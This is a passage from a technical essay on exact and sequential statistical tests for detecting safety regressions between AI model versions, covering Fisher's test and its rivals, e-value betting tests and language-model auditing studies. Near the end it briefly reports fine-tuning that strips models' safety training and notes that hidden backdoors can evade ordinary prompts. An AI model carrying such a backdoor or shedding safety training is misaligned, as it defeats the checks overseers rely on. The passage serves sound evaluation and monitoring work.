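which resembles Fermat's equation with binomial coefficients in place of powers. Every n has the solution x = y = 2n − 1, z = 2n. Others are rare once n reaches 4. A computer search of n up to 500, with z at most 500 larger than n, found only seven.

A constructed example with discordant pairs shows how an observation can be worthless. Set the level at 1/32. With five pairs, the best test flags a clean sweep, and its power is π⁵. With six pairs, a clean sweep has a probability of only 1/64 under the null hypothesis, which leaves another 1/64 to spend. The best test spends it on the results with five pairs against the new version and one against the old, flagging one in six of them at random. Its power is

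$$\pi^6+\tfrac16\cdot 6\,\pi^5(1-\pi)=\pi^5.$$

This is the same as throwing away one of the six pairs at random and applying the five-pair test to the rest. No test at that level has more power with six pairs. A seventh pair does help, raising the power from 0.33 to 0.37 when π is 0.8.

Finner and Strassburger called this effect a paradox in the case of a single proportion. *Redundant observations at testing i. i. d. random variables* (Konopka and Schmitz, 2003) addresses the broader question of when an observation is redundant in this sense.

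For a developer the practical difference is small, because nobody wants a random number to decide a release. A developer could get the power of the five-pair test by deciding in advance to ignore any discordant pair after the fifth, but the test is no longer exact if the developer chooses what to ignore after seeing the results. Statisticians have built tests that recover some of the lost power without randomizing, but *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) points out that none of them is guaranteed to be the most powerful for every pair of failure rates.

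### Flags raised at a low point

At the bottom of a tooth in the power curve, power is low because the cutoff is strict. A strict cutoff also makes false alarms rarer, so a flag from a suite of that size deserves more trust.

Suppose one new version in ten has a regression like the one in the McNemar table and the rest have none. With seven discordant pairs, the test flags 21% of the real regressions and 0.8% of the harmless versions, so about 75% of its flags are correct. With eight pairs, it flags 50% of the real regressions and 3.5% of the harmless versions, so only about 61% of its flags are correct, even though the test is more powerful.

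The lower chance of catching a regression makes a result without a flag less reassuring. If the test on seven discordant pairs raises no flag, the probability of a regression falls only from 10% to about 8%, compared with about 5% for eight pairs. The test on seven pairs misses four out of five regressions of this kind, so losing a flag when the number of discordant pairs grows from five to seven is poor evidence that the new version is safe.

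The dips in power shrink as the number of discordant pairs grows, and for a fixed true difference, power tends to 1. For n pairs, the cutoff is roughly n/2 + 0.82√n, while the expected count against the new version is πn. When π is above one half, the gap between the two grows in proportion to n, but the random variation in the count grows only with √n. With 100 pairs and π at 0.8, significance requires a count of at least 59 against the new version, and the expected count is 80 with a standard deviation of 4, so the test is very unlikely to miss the regression. The dips are already small at 23 pairs, where adding two more pairs lowers the power only from 0.93 to 0.89.

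So the sawtooth can explain why adding a few items made the test worse at catching a regression, but not why a suite ten times as large shows no difference.

### Choosing a suite size

To plan a suite, a developer picks the smallest regression worth catching and a target for power, often 80% or 90%, and then calculates exact power for a range of sizes. Because of the sawtooth, power can reach the target at one size and fall below it again at a larger one. Krishnamoorthy and Peng take the smallest sample that reaches the target, and warn that other ways of searching can give a larger sample than necessary. SAS suggests that it may be better to choose more conservatively and take the size from which power stays above the target. For the airline, the two rules give 119 and 130 flights. For the check of a 20% failure rate against a 5% standard, with a power target of 90%, they give 38 and 45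 items.

The smallest size is fine if the developer is certain to end up with exactly that many usable results. That is hard to guarantee in AI evaluations, because some runs time out, graders leave some responses unscored, and broken items have to be removed. A developer who planned for 38 items would fall below the target after losing two or adding three. The more cautious rule requires seven more items here and avoids both problems.

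When both versions are tested on the same items, the developer chooses the number of items but not the number of discordant pairs (items on which the versions disagree). The power of the suite is therefore an average over the possible numbers of discordant pairs. This averaging can remove the drops in power that otherwise occur as the set grows, which makes planning easier. In a constructed example, the versions disagree on 20% of items and 80% of the disagreements go against the new version, so its true failure rate is 12 percentage points higher. The exact McNemar test then has a power of about 25% with 30 items and 83% with 100, and every added item raises it. If the versions disagree on only 2% of items, with the same split, the developer needs around 1,000 items to expect 20 discordant pairs, the number expected from 100 items in the first case.

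With separate items for each version, Fisher's test also averages over different totals of failures. When failures are rare, though, only a few totals are likely, and dips like the one between 15 and 16 items remain. A less conservative test needs a smaller suite. Wellek (2015), in *Nearly exact sample size calculation for powerful non-randomized tests*, found that Boschloo's test, a more powerful relative of Fisher's, needs a sample size between those for the randomized and ordinary Fisher tests. The midpoint is usually close enough that the planner can skip the full calculation.

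## Fisher's test and its less conservative rivals

Fisher's test is conservative because it treats the total number of failures as fixed. If two versions produce four failures between them, the test calculates the p-value from only the five ways of dividing those four. With so few possible results, there are few possible p-values, and the actual false-alarm rate can be well below the allowed rate. Statisticians have argued since 1945 about whether to accept this. Defenders say that fixing the total makes the p-value relevant to the data at hand, while critics say that it wastes power and have built tests that drop the condition or soften its effect.

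### The case for fixing the total

Fisher's test holds the total number of failures fixed, even though the developer chooses only the number of items. Yates argues that this is reasonable because the total shows how sensitive the comparison is but gives almost no information about which version is worse. Fisher called such a quantity an ancillary statistic. On this view, averaging over totals that did not occur makes as little sense as averaging over suite sizes that the developer did not use.

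Yates illustrates this with a bet, adapted here to model versions. Suppose each version runs on five items and has a true failure rate of 50%, and a gambler bets that the new version will have at least three more failures than the old one. The probability is 0.055, so fair odds are about 17 to 1. Now suppose the gambler learns the total number of failures across both versions before betting. If the total is five, the probability of winning is 0.103. If it is three or seven, the probability is 0.083, for four or six it is 0.024, and for any other total it is zero. A gambler who bets at 17 to 1 only when the total is three, five or seven gains an average of 68% of the stake per bet. The 0.055 probability is correct only for someone who doesn't know the total, and a developer always knows it.

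In *Hypothesis Testing in Contingency Tables*, Keer (2023) retells a similar example from Fisher about flower seeds. A gardener plants ten seeds to test whether half the seeds in a bag produce white flowers. Nine come up, and all of them are white. If the colors are equally common, the probability that nine flowers all have the same color is 1/256. If the calculation also covered repetitions in which a different number of seeds came up, the p-value would depend on the gardener's skill. A bad gardener would get stronger evidence from the same nine flowers, which Fisher thought absurd.

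The defense also changes how to interpret the test's low false-alarm rate. In the 1940s the statistician Egon Pearson described a check on batches of anti-tank shot in which testers fired 12 shots from the new batch and 12 standard ones at a plate. Yates pointed out that if nearly all the shots penetrate, or nearly none do, no split between the two groups can be significant. Such results should be labeled "No verdict" and the batch tested again.

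The same thing happens on small safety suites. With ten items per version and a true failure rate of 10% for both, Fisher's test at the 0.05 level raises a false alarm only 0.45% of the time. But 87% of these evaluations produce three or fewer failures across both versions, which is too few for the test to flag any difference. In the other 13%, the false-alarm rate is 3.4%. Most of the test's apparent conservatism therefore comes from the shortage of failures. Reading "not significant" as "safe" when there are so few failures is a mistake that has little to do with the choice of Fisher's test.

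George Barnard, who proposed the first rival test in 1945, withdrew it in 1949 after corresponding with Fisher. In the discussion of Yates's paper, he considered three failures out of three against none out of three. Under an alternative in which the odds of failure differ about sevenfold, he found that the split of failures between the two groups contains almost 14 times as much information as the total number of failures. The total therefore contains a little information. Fay and Hunsberger cite later work by Herman Chernoff, who found that this information is small unless the two true rates are very far apart.

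Yates's complaint about fixed significance levels applies even to tossing a coin. The probability of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is 0.055, and the probability of nine or more is 0.011. A test of the coin at the nominal 5% level therefore has an actual level of 1.1%, even though it conditions only on the number of tosses. On this view, the fixed threshold explains why the flag was lost when the p-value rose from 0.0498 to 0.0506.

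Yates and Dupont both favored doubling the one-sided p-value when a two-sided one is needed, and Fisher had defended the practice in a 1946 letter. An experimenter who would act on a difference in either direction at the 5% level is in effect using a 2.5% threshold for each direction, and doubling the p-value is the same as halving the threshold.

### The case against it

Joseph Berkson criticized Fisher's test in 1978 with calculations that Yates reproduces. When both groups have a true rate of one half, a one-sided Fisher test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm 2.1% of the time with 10 observations per group, 2.9% with 50 and only 4.0% with 200. If the test is meant to limit false alarms to one in twenty harmless releases, it is stricter than it needs to be, and the developer misses more regressions as a result.

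Yates thought these figures irrelevant. Berkson had given the example of a new drug that cures 30 of 35 patients, while the current one cures 24 of 35. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.077, and a normal approximation without a continuity correction gives 0.044. Berkson thought a scientist might call Fisher's test destructive here. Yates replied that a significance level of one in 13 was by no means negligible evidence for the drug, and that no one should decide the matter on a single trial of that size.

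Yates used a p-value to judge the strength of the evidence in one table, so it made sense for him to leave out tables with other totals. Berkson wanted to know how often a rule would be wrong over many uses, in which the totals vary. A release check is a rule that a developer applies repeatedly, with a threshold that someone has to set beforehand. Berkson's question is therefore more natural here, even if Yates had the better argument about interpreting a single experiment.

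Agresti (2001), in *Exact inference for categorical data*, suspects that much of the philosophical disagreement comes from the large numerical differences between the methods when counts are small. He mentions a proposal to get around this by setting the significance level to a p-value that the test can reach. That is hard for a release check, because the reachable p-values depend on the total number of failures, which the developer learns only from the evaluation.

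### Barnard's unconditional test

A test that does not fix the total has to deal with the unknown failure rate θ that the two versions share if there is no regression. It ranks every possible pair of failure counts, from most to least unfavorable to the new version, and takes the highest probability over θ of a result ranked at least as high as the observed one:

$$p=\max_{0\le\theta\le1}P_\theta(\text{rank at least as high as observed}).$$

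The test is valid because the true θ cannot give a higher probability than the worst one. Barnard also required a convexity condition, under which an extra failure by the new version, or one fewer by the old, never lowers a result's rank. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Statistical Tests Using Integer Programming*, use a theorem showing that under this condition the false-alarm probability is highest when the two rates are equal, so the case where the new version is actually safer needs no separate check.

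Barnard's own ranking starts with the most extreme result and adds the others step by step. At each step, the convexity condition leaves a few candidates for the next place. One calculates the maximum false-alarm probability that would result from adding each candidate, and adds the candidate for which this maximum is lowest. Tied candidates enter the list at the same time.

With three items per version, the list starts with three failures against none, which has probability θ³(1 − θ)³. This is at most 1/64, or 0.016, while Fisher's p-value for the same result is 0.05. Two against none and three against one tie for next place, so both join the list. The maximum total probability then rises to 7/64, or 0.109, while Fisher's test gives 0.2 for either result.

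Yates also had an answer to the figure of 1/64. It is the product of 1/20 and 20/64, and 20/64 is the probability that six runs with a failure rate of one half produce three failures in all. The dispute is about whether the p-value should include the factor of 20/64.

### Boschloo's test and the Berger–Boos refinement

Boschloo's test, from 1970, ranks results by their Fisher p-values. Boschloo first presented it as a way to raise Fisher's cutoff until the false-alarm probability comes close to the chosen level. With ten items per version and a level of 0.05, Fisher's test has a size of only 2.1%. The next results are five failures against one, with a Fisher p-value of 0.070, and six against two, with 0.085. Flagging these and their mirror images (nine against five and eight against four) raises the size to about 4.5%. Flagging the next result, seven against three, with 0.089, would raise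 it to at least 5.8%. Boschloo's test therefore flags any result whose Fisher p-value is 0.085 or less.

Boschloo's test raises Fisher's cutoff without losing validity. It flags everything that Fisher's test flags, so it is never less powerful, and for a regression from 10% to 40% the power rises from 29% to 39%. Keer proves that using the raised cutoff is equivalent to using an ordinary p-value, which is the highest probability, over all θ, of a Fisher p-value at or below the observed one. For four failures against none, this is 0.021, about half of Fisher's 0.043.

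There is a weakness in maximizing over every θ. If two versions have four failures in 2,000 runs, nobody believes that the common failure rate is 50%, but a rate of 50% may still determine the p-value. Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed a repair in 1994. They first compute a confidence interval C for θ that misses the true value with a small probability γ, and then search only inside it:

$$p=\max_{\theta\in C}P_\theta(\text{rank at least as high as observed})+\gamma.$$

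Adding γ accounts for the possibility that the interval is wrong, so the test stays valid. Baas and colleagues used γ = 0.0005 and found that the refinement sometimes raised power by 30% when the two groups were of very unequal size, without substantial losses elsewhere.

### The mid-p value

The simplest alternative, the mid-p value, keeps Fisher's calculation but counts only half the probability of the observed result. For four failures against none on ten items per version, it gives 0.022 instead of 0.043. Agresti explains that a randomized test multiplies the probability of the observed result by a random number between 0 and 1, and the mid-p value replaces that number with its average, one half. If there is no difference between the versions, the mid-p value averages one half, as a p-value for continuous data would. An ordinary p-value for counts is higher on average.

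The less conservative tests don't guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen significance level. Suppose two versions disagree on four shared items, and the new version does worse on all four. The one-sided mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031, and flags a regression at the 0.05 level. But if the versions are equally safe, all four disagreements will go against the new one with probability 1/16, so the false-alarm rate among comparisons with four discordant pairs (items on which the versions disagree) is 6.25%.

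In practice the excess is usually small or absent, because the number of discordant pairs or failures varies between evaluations, and the cases where the test is conservative offset the others. With ten separate items per version, the mid-p test flags the same results as Boschloo's test, so its size is about 4.5%. Fay and Hunsberger report a study by Hirji, Tan and Elashoff of 3,125 combinations of sample sizes and common rates. The mid-p test at the 5% level typically kept its false-alarm rate at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of them.

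Agresti recommends the mid-p value as a compromise for very discrete data, except where someone needs a guaranteed error rate, as in drug approval or a lawsuit. A developer who has publicly promised a maximum false-alarm rate also needs that guarantee, but the mid-p value is suitable for one who only wants a sensible internal check.

### How much power the rivals gain

Lydersen, Laake and Fagerland (2007), in *Bedre hypotesetester i 2x2 tabeller* ("Better hypothesis tests in 2×2 tables"), calculated how many observations per group each test needs to distinguish rates of 3% and 20% with 80% power at the 5% level. Fisher's test needs 60, while the unconditional test and the mid-p test each need 52. A developer comparing two model versions with these rates would have to run eight more items on each version with Fisher's test to have the same chance of detecting the regression.

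The same talk applies the tests to a trial of epinephrine for children with cardiac arrest. One of 34 children on a high dose was alive after 24 hours, against seven of 34 on the standard dose. The two-sided p-value is 0.054 from Fisher's test, 0.030 from the mid-p test and 0.028 from the unconditional test. The Berger–Boos refinement, with γ at one in a million, limits the search to survival rates between about 1% and 40% and leaves the unconditional p-value unchanged. In another example, about a genetic variant and an eye condition, the refinement moves the unconditional p-value below 0.05, from 0.0514 to 0.0490. Lydersen and colleagues advise readers to "practically never use Fisher's exact test".

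Baas and colleagues search for the most powerful test that a given design allows. They treat this as a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of objects without exceeding a weight limit. The objects are the possible results. A result's value is the power gained by flagging it, averaged over all pairs of rates in which the new rate is higher. Its weight is the false-alarm probability added by flagging it, and the total weight must not exceed the significance level at any of 101 rates, from 0 to 1, shared by both versions. They use an optimization program to choose which results to flag, subject to Barnard's convexity condition.

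They compared designs with 20, 50 and 100 participants in total, at a one-sided level of 0.025. These are some of the power figures, with the control group as the old version and the event as a failure:

| Runs (old, new) | True failure rates | Fisher | Boschloo with Berger–Boos | Average-power knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10% and 68% | 62.9% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| 25, 25 | 2% and 29% | 68.1% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
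| 25, 25 | 10% and 45% | 72.3% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| 50, 50 | 2% and 18% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 82.2% |
| 50, 50 | 10% and 33% | 75.7% | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| 20, 80 | 2% and 18% | 25.0% | 48.9% | 55.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from switching away from Fisher's test, and the optimization adds at most a few points in the balanced designs shown. The gain also shrinks as the suite grows. Averaged over all regressions, the knapsack test beats Fisher's by ten percentage points with ten runs per version, but by only three with 50. In the last row, the developer has few results for the old version and many for the new one. Fisher's test then has low power when failures are rare, and a rival test can double it.

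An unconditional test is not automatically better, because a poor ranking of the possible results can leave it with little power. Fay and Hunsberger give an example with 20 observations per group, true rates of 40% and 80%, and a one-sided level of 0.025. The test has 73% power when it ranks results by Fisher's mid-p value, but almost zero power when it ranks them by the estimated ratio of the two rates, even after breaking ties.

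### Adding items under the rival tests

The rivals do rescue the flag that disappeared at the 16th item. These are one-sided p-values for the constructed result of four failures against none:

| Items per version | Fisher | Boschloo | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| 15 | 0.0498 | 0.022 | 0.0249 |
| 16 | 0.0506 | 0.025 | 0.0253 |
| Limit | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |

But all three columns still rise as the developer adds items that both versions pass. For the mid-p value, this follows from the behavior of Fisher's test, because the mid-p value is the average of the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one and the probability of a strictly more extreme result. Adding items that both versions pass cannot lower either probability.

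So the mid-p test has the same problem, but with different results. Three failures against none are significant at seven items per version, with a mid-p value of 0.048. At eight items the value is exactly 0.05, and at nine it is 0.051, so the result is no longer flagged. Six failures against two stop being significant between 10 and 11 items per version, when the value rises from 0.047 to 0.052. Fisher's test would not have flagged either result.

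Boschloo's p-value starts at half of Fisher's but approaches 0.0625 as the suite grows, because it is the highest false-alarm probability of Fisher's test over all θ. On a very large suite in which both versions fail half their items, so many counts are possible that Fisher's test with a cutoff of 0.0625 has a false-alarm probability close to 0.0625. The flag for four failures against none therefore eventually disappears because of a failure rate that the data have long ruled out. The Berger–Boos refinement prevents this. With γ at 0.001, the search over θ stops at about 16 expected failures in total, and the p-value levels off near 0.04. The refinement is therefore more important for a growing suite with rare failures than it seems in the epinephrine trial.

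The dips in power survive as well. This constructed table repeats the earlier comparison for discordant pairs, each with an 80% chance of going against the new version, at the 0.05 level:

| Discordant pairs | Power, exact McNemar | Power, mid-p McNemar | Size, mid-p McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.063 |
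| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.055 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.033 |

The mid-p test has much more power than the exact test at four, seven and ten pairs, the same numbers at which its size exceeds 0.05. At every other number of pairs in the table, the two tests reject the null hypothesis in the same cases. The mid-p test's power still falls from seven pairs to nine.

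Boschloo's test can also lose power when items are added, but at different sample sizes from Fisher's test. In Fay and Hunsberger's example with four items per version, adding a fifth item for the old version lowers the power of Fisher's test. Boschloo's test starts with the same power of 43%, but the fifth item raises it to 77% because the test can then also flag three failures against none and four against one. If the new version gets a fifth item as well, the power of Boschloo's test drops to 74%, which is no higher than that of Fisher's test at five items each.

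Other unconditional tests have the same problem, as the example from Vos and Hudson showed. Dropping the condition on the total makes the steps smaller, but any non-randomized yes-or-no test on whole-number counts still has them.

### How maximizing power can make p-values inconsistent

A less obvious drawback of maximizing power is that a result can be significant at a stricter level but not at a looser one. Suppose, as a constructed example, that three results are candidates for a flag. Result A has a 3% probability if there is no regression and a 30% probability if there is one. Results B and C each have a 2.5% probability without a regression and a 22% probability with one. At a level of 3%, the most powerful test flags only A, for a power of 30%. At 5%, it flags B and C instead, for a power of 44%, because A together with either of them would exceed the 5% limit.

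Statisticians say that the sets of flagged results are then not nested. Keer also used integer programming to build powerful tests, and warns that their flagged sets are not guaranteed to be nested, which limits their use. Baas and colleagues avoid the problem by first finding the flagged set for one chosen significance level, then requiring the sets for looser levels to contain it and those for stricter levels to fit inside it. The resulting p-values are valid, but the test is optimal only at the chosen level.

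Confidence intervals can fail in the same way. Fay and Hunsberger describe a method by Weizhen Wang that makes one-sided intervals as small as possible. For two successes in seven trials against two in five, raising the confidence level from 95% to 96% narrows the method's interval, moving the lower limit for the difference from −0.467 to −0.442.

A related fault is incoherence, which means that making the null hypothesis broader can make the p-value smaller. In an example that Fay and Hunsberger take from Joachim Röhmel, 130 of 248 patients fail on the control treatment and 76 of 170 on a new one. An unconditional test based on the score statistic gives p = 0.0226 for the claim that the new treatment's failure rate is less than 2.5 percentage points higher. The p-value should be no larger for the weaker claim that the rate is less than 2.6 points higher, but it is 0.0240. The score statistic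 measures distance from the hypothesized difference, so changing that difference changes how the test ranks the possible results. A developer who tests a regression against a tolerance could have the same problem.

Fay and Hunsberger advise against maximizing power for its own sake. They recommend one-sided p-values, or two-sided ones that split the error equally between the two directions. For quick calculation, they suggest the one-sided Fisher test with the "melded" confidence intervals developed by Fay, Proschan and Brittain, which agree with the test's p-values. For more power, they suggest a one-sided unconditional test that ranks the possible results in an order that doesn't depend on the significance level or the hypothesized difference. Fisher's mid-p value can provide this ranking, and the test remains valid because the mid-p value is used only to order the results. If validity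 is not essential, they consider the mid-p value itself a good approximation to the more powerful unconditional tests.

For a regression check, the unconditional test with that ranking is probably the best of these, with the Berger–Boos refinement when failures are rare, but the developer has to choose it before seeing the counts. Baas and colleagues reanalyzed a Merck trial in which eight of 148 people in one group developed a rash and one of 132 in the other. At a one-sided level of 0.025, Fisher's test just misses significance with a p-value of 0.027. Boschloo's test with the refinement gives 0.016, and the average-power knapsack test gives 0.012. Another knapsack test, designed to maximize the lowest power over a range of alternatives, gives 0.22. Each test controls false alarms when used alone, but trying several and reporting the smallest p-value removes that protection.

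## Tests that allow checking after every addition

The tests in the previous sections limit the false-alarm probability of one comparison at one planned size. A developer with a growing suite makes many comparisons, checking at 50 items, adding more and checking again, and would act on a flag from any of them. Supporters of sequential testing therefore think the limit should cover the whole series of checks, so that the probability of ever flagging a harmless version stays at or below the chosen level. They consider this more important than the choice between Fisher's test and its rivals.

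### How repeated checks inflate false alarms

Suppose two equally safe versions run on the same items. After every new discordant pair, the developer repeats the one-sided exact McNemar test at the 0.05 level, ready to stop at the first flag. In this constructed example, the false-alarm probability grows like this:

| Discordant pairs so far | One check, at this size only | A check after every pair |
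|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| 30 | 4.9% | 12.9% |

Every single check stays within its limit, but by the eighth pair the series as a whole is already above 5%.

Repeated checking raises the probability of a false alarm. For normally distributed data and equally spaced two-sided tests at the 0.05 level, that probability is 8.3% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with 20. The increase is smaller for exact tests on small counts, which are conservative. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with 100 checks and found false positives in 37.6% of runs. With a procedure designed for repeated checks, of the kind described below, the rate was 2.2%.

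With enough checks, a false alarm becomes practically certain. Suppose the developer checks each time the suite has grown a hundredfold. At each check 99% of the data are new, so the result is almost independent of the earlier ones (the correlation between successive test statistics is 0.1), and each check has about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. No real suite grows that far, but the same reasoning applies to any fixed threshold on an ordinary p-value. However strict the threshold, it can't limit the false-alarm probability over an unlimited series of checks.

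### Group-sequential tests

Medical researchers have long dealt with this by using group-sequential designs. They fix the maximum sample size and the number of analyses in advance, and set a stricter threshold for each analysis to keep the false-alarm probability of the whole series at the chosen level.

Hakhu (2014), in *Unconditional Exact Tests for Binomial Proportions in the Group Sequential Setting*, describes a 1980s leukemia trial that compared a new drug, idarubicin, with the standard one. The investigators planned up to four analyses, at 25, 45, 65 and 90 patients per group, and used O'Brien–Fleming limits, which are very strict early and relax later. With 45 patients per group, 35 on the new drug and 25 on the standard one were in complete remission. The test statistic of 2.236 would be significant in a single two-sided test at the 0.05 level, which requires 1.96, but the limit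 at that analysis was 2.863, so the trial continued. With 65 per group, the counts were 51 and 38, and the statistic of 2.454 exceeded the new limit of 2.382. The difference in remission rates had narrowed slightly, but the larger sample made it stronger evidence, and the monitoring board recommended stopping.

The limits in that trial relied on a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate for small counts. Hakhu compared several exact replacements and recommends what is in effect Boschloo's test at every analysis. The test's behavior still varies with the sample sizes and the stopping rule, so Hakhu advises calculating each design's error rates explicitly.

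This approach suits a developer who knows that the suite will grow in, say, four batches, but it works less well when the suite grows whenever someone writes more items. The four planned checks together use all of the permitted false-alarm probability, so if the developer tests again after a fifth batch, the overall probability is no longer guaranteed to stay within the limit. The developer can allow for an unlimited number of checks by halving the significance level each time (0.025, 0.0125 and so on), but by the tenth check the level is about 0.00005.

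### Betting on the discordant pairs

Tests based on e-values need no schedule for checking results. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no regression. One way to build an e-value is to place imaginary bets.

In this constructed example, the developer starts with one unit of money and bets on each discordant pair that the new version will be the one to fail. The developer multiplies the wealth by 1.6 when only the new version fails and by 0.4 when only the old one does. Items that both versions pass or both fail leave it unchanged. After b pairs against the new version and c against the old one, the wealth is

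$$W=1.6^{\,b}\times0.4^{\,c}.$$

The developer flags a regression as soon as W reaches 20, which is 1/0.05.

Let π be the probability that the next discordant pair goes against the new version, given everything seen so far. The expected factor for that pair is

$$1.6\,\pi+0.4\,(1-\pi)=0.4+1.2\,\pi.$$

If there is no regression, π is at most one half and the expected factor is at most 1, so the developer's expected wealth never rises above the starting unit.

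Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms. Suppose the developer stops betting once the wealth reaches 20 and keeps the money. Call the wealth under this policy W*. Declining further bets cannot make an unfavorable game favorable, so the expected value of W* after n pairs is still at most 1. If W has reached 20 by then, W* is at least 20, and otherwise it is at least zero. Therefore

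$$1\ \ge\ E[W^*_n]\ \ge\ 20\cdot P(W\text{ reaches }20\text{ within }n\text{ pairs}).$$

Dividing by 20 shows that the probability of a false alarm within n pairs is at most 5%. Since this is true for any n, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is also at most 5%, even in an endless series. The test is anytime-valid, meaning that the developer can check as often as they like and stop whenever they like. In this example the probability is about 3.7%, which is below the limit because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it exactly.

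The flexibility has a price, as these cutoffs show:

| Pairs against the old version | Pairs against the new one needed, exact McNemar, single check | Needed, e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 |
| 10 | 20 | 26 |

Six straight failures of the new version bring the wealth to 16.8 and seven bring it to 26.8, so the e-value test needs seven, while a single fixed-size test needs five. Under Fisher's test, four failures against none lost its flag at the 16th item. On shared items, that result brings the wealth to only 6.6, so the e-value test, like McNemar's, would not have flagged it at any suite size. If each version has its own items, the developer can pair them in advance and bet on the pairs in which only one version fails.

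### When the evidence weakens after a flag

Suppose the first seven discordant pairs all go against the new version. The wealth is 26.8, and the developer flags a regression. The developer then adds items to be more certain, and the next discordant pair goes against the old version. The wealth falls to 10.7, well below the threshold.

An e-value can fall after a flag, but the decision to flag keeps its error guarantee. The 5% limit applies to the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20, so a later fall doesn't affect it. The developer can also report an anytime-valid p-value, which is 1 divided by the highest wealth so far. Here it is 0.037, and later results cannot raise it. Repeated Fisher or McNemar tests provide no such guarantee. Each p-value is calculated as if it were the only one, so when two of them disagree, neither can validly be treated as final.

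The developer may still withdraw the flag. This can only reduce false alarms, so the guarantee holds, but the developer will then miss some real regressions.

Even when the guarantee holds, a flagged version may be harmless. At most one harmless version in 20 would ever get a flag, but the share of flags that are false also depends on how common regressions are. In this example, we can calculate the probability of a regression because the factors 1.6 and 0.4 are the ratios 0.8/0.5 and 0.2/0.5. The wealth is therefore how many times more probable the results are if 80% of discordant pairs go against the new version than if half of them do. Suppose again that one new version in ten has a regression of that kind and the others are harmless. The probability of a regression is 75% when the wealth is 26.8, and it falls to 54% after the next pair favors the new version. The added item should make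 the developer much less confident that there is a regression, even though the original flag followed the test's rules.

The guarantee also covers only one comparison between two versions, and each new release adds another comparison with its own chance of a false alarm. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, gives the k-th update a share of the total error budget proportional to 1/k². With a total of 0.05 and the bets above, the first update would need eight straight failures to be flagged, and the tenth would need 18.

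### Applications to language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) provide an early application in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They send each prompt to the old and the new model and score both responses between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from all earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ, and its output determines the bet on the next batch. The bet is fair because the network has never seen that batch. To allow for small changes, they divide each factor by a number that depends on a chosen tolerance.

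They first removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning, saving ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the version closest to the original in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 samples each. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also ran the test with a tolerance on five versions of Llama 3 that had become more toxic while learning unrelated tasks. The test always detected the change at strict tolerances, but did so less often as the tolerance approached the true size of the change. In two cases where the change was within the tolerance, the test flagged the model in 3 of 24 runs. That is above 5%, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would flag three or more of 24 runs about 12% of the time.

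The test checks for any change in the scores, good or bad. In one experiment it flagged a model for being much better at translation, so a developer who wants to detect regressions has to check the direction of the change separately. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test can miss very isolated changes, such as a hidden backdoor that ordinary prompts do not trigger.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses almost the same bets as the constructed example, with factors of 1.5 and 0.5 and a threshold of 20, but tests for improvements. An AI agent repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and must decide which changes to keep. In one experiment, the agent's answers varied at random and no real gain was available. An agent that kept every change with a higher score on 40 practice problems accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate check on 120 other problems found that 72% to 100% of the accepted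 changes brought no improvement. With the betting test, the agent accepted fewer than one change per run. But an ordinary paired test at a fixed size did about as well in the main experiments, so they mostly show the value of using some test and are weaker evidence for the value of anytime validity.

Balachandran uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true difference, however long the series gets. Two versions that give the same answer must get the same score, so people only need to label inputs on which the versions disagree. In simulations with 715 pairs of classifiers, the method flagged, within 5,000 inputs, 651 of the 660 streams with regressions of at least two percentage points, and it never flagged a harmless update in 2,406 opportunities. To certify harmless updates with more than 1% disagreement, it needed a median of 327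 labels, compared with 2,906 when labeling every input. The guarantees do not extend to evaluations in which a judge scores open-ended text, as many safety evaluations do.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. A prompt counts as +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does and 0 otherwise. SOLD runs four betting tests at once to check whether the average is above or below the tolerance in each direction. Declaring an improvement or a decline takes one rejection, and declaring the change negligible takes two. Whatever the true change is, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true hypotheses. Each test therefore gets half of the allowed error, which raises its threshold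 from 20 to 40 at the 0.05 level.

Human labels determine the outcome of each bet. An AI judge predicts those outcomes and helps choose which prompts people label. Zhou and colleagues replayed updates from two question-answering datasets with known answers. On EVOUNA, SOLD needed the fewest labels in 12 of 16 cases, and Balachandran's method needed 2.6 times as many on average. On MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, a variant that corrects the judge's probabilities as labels arrive needed the fewest labels in all eight cases. No method made a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 runs.

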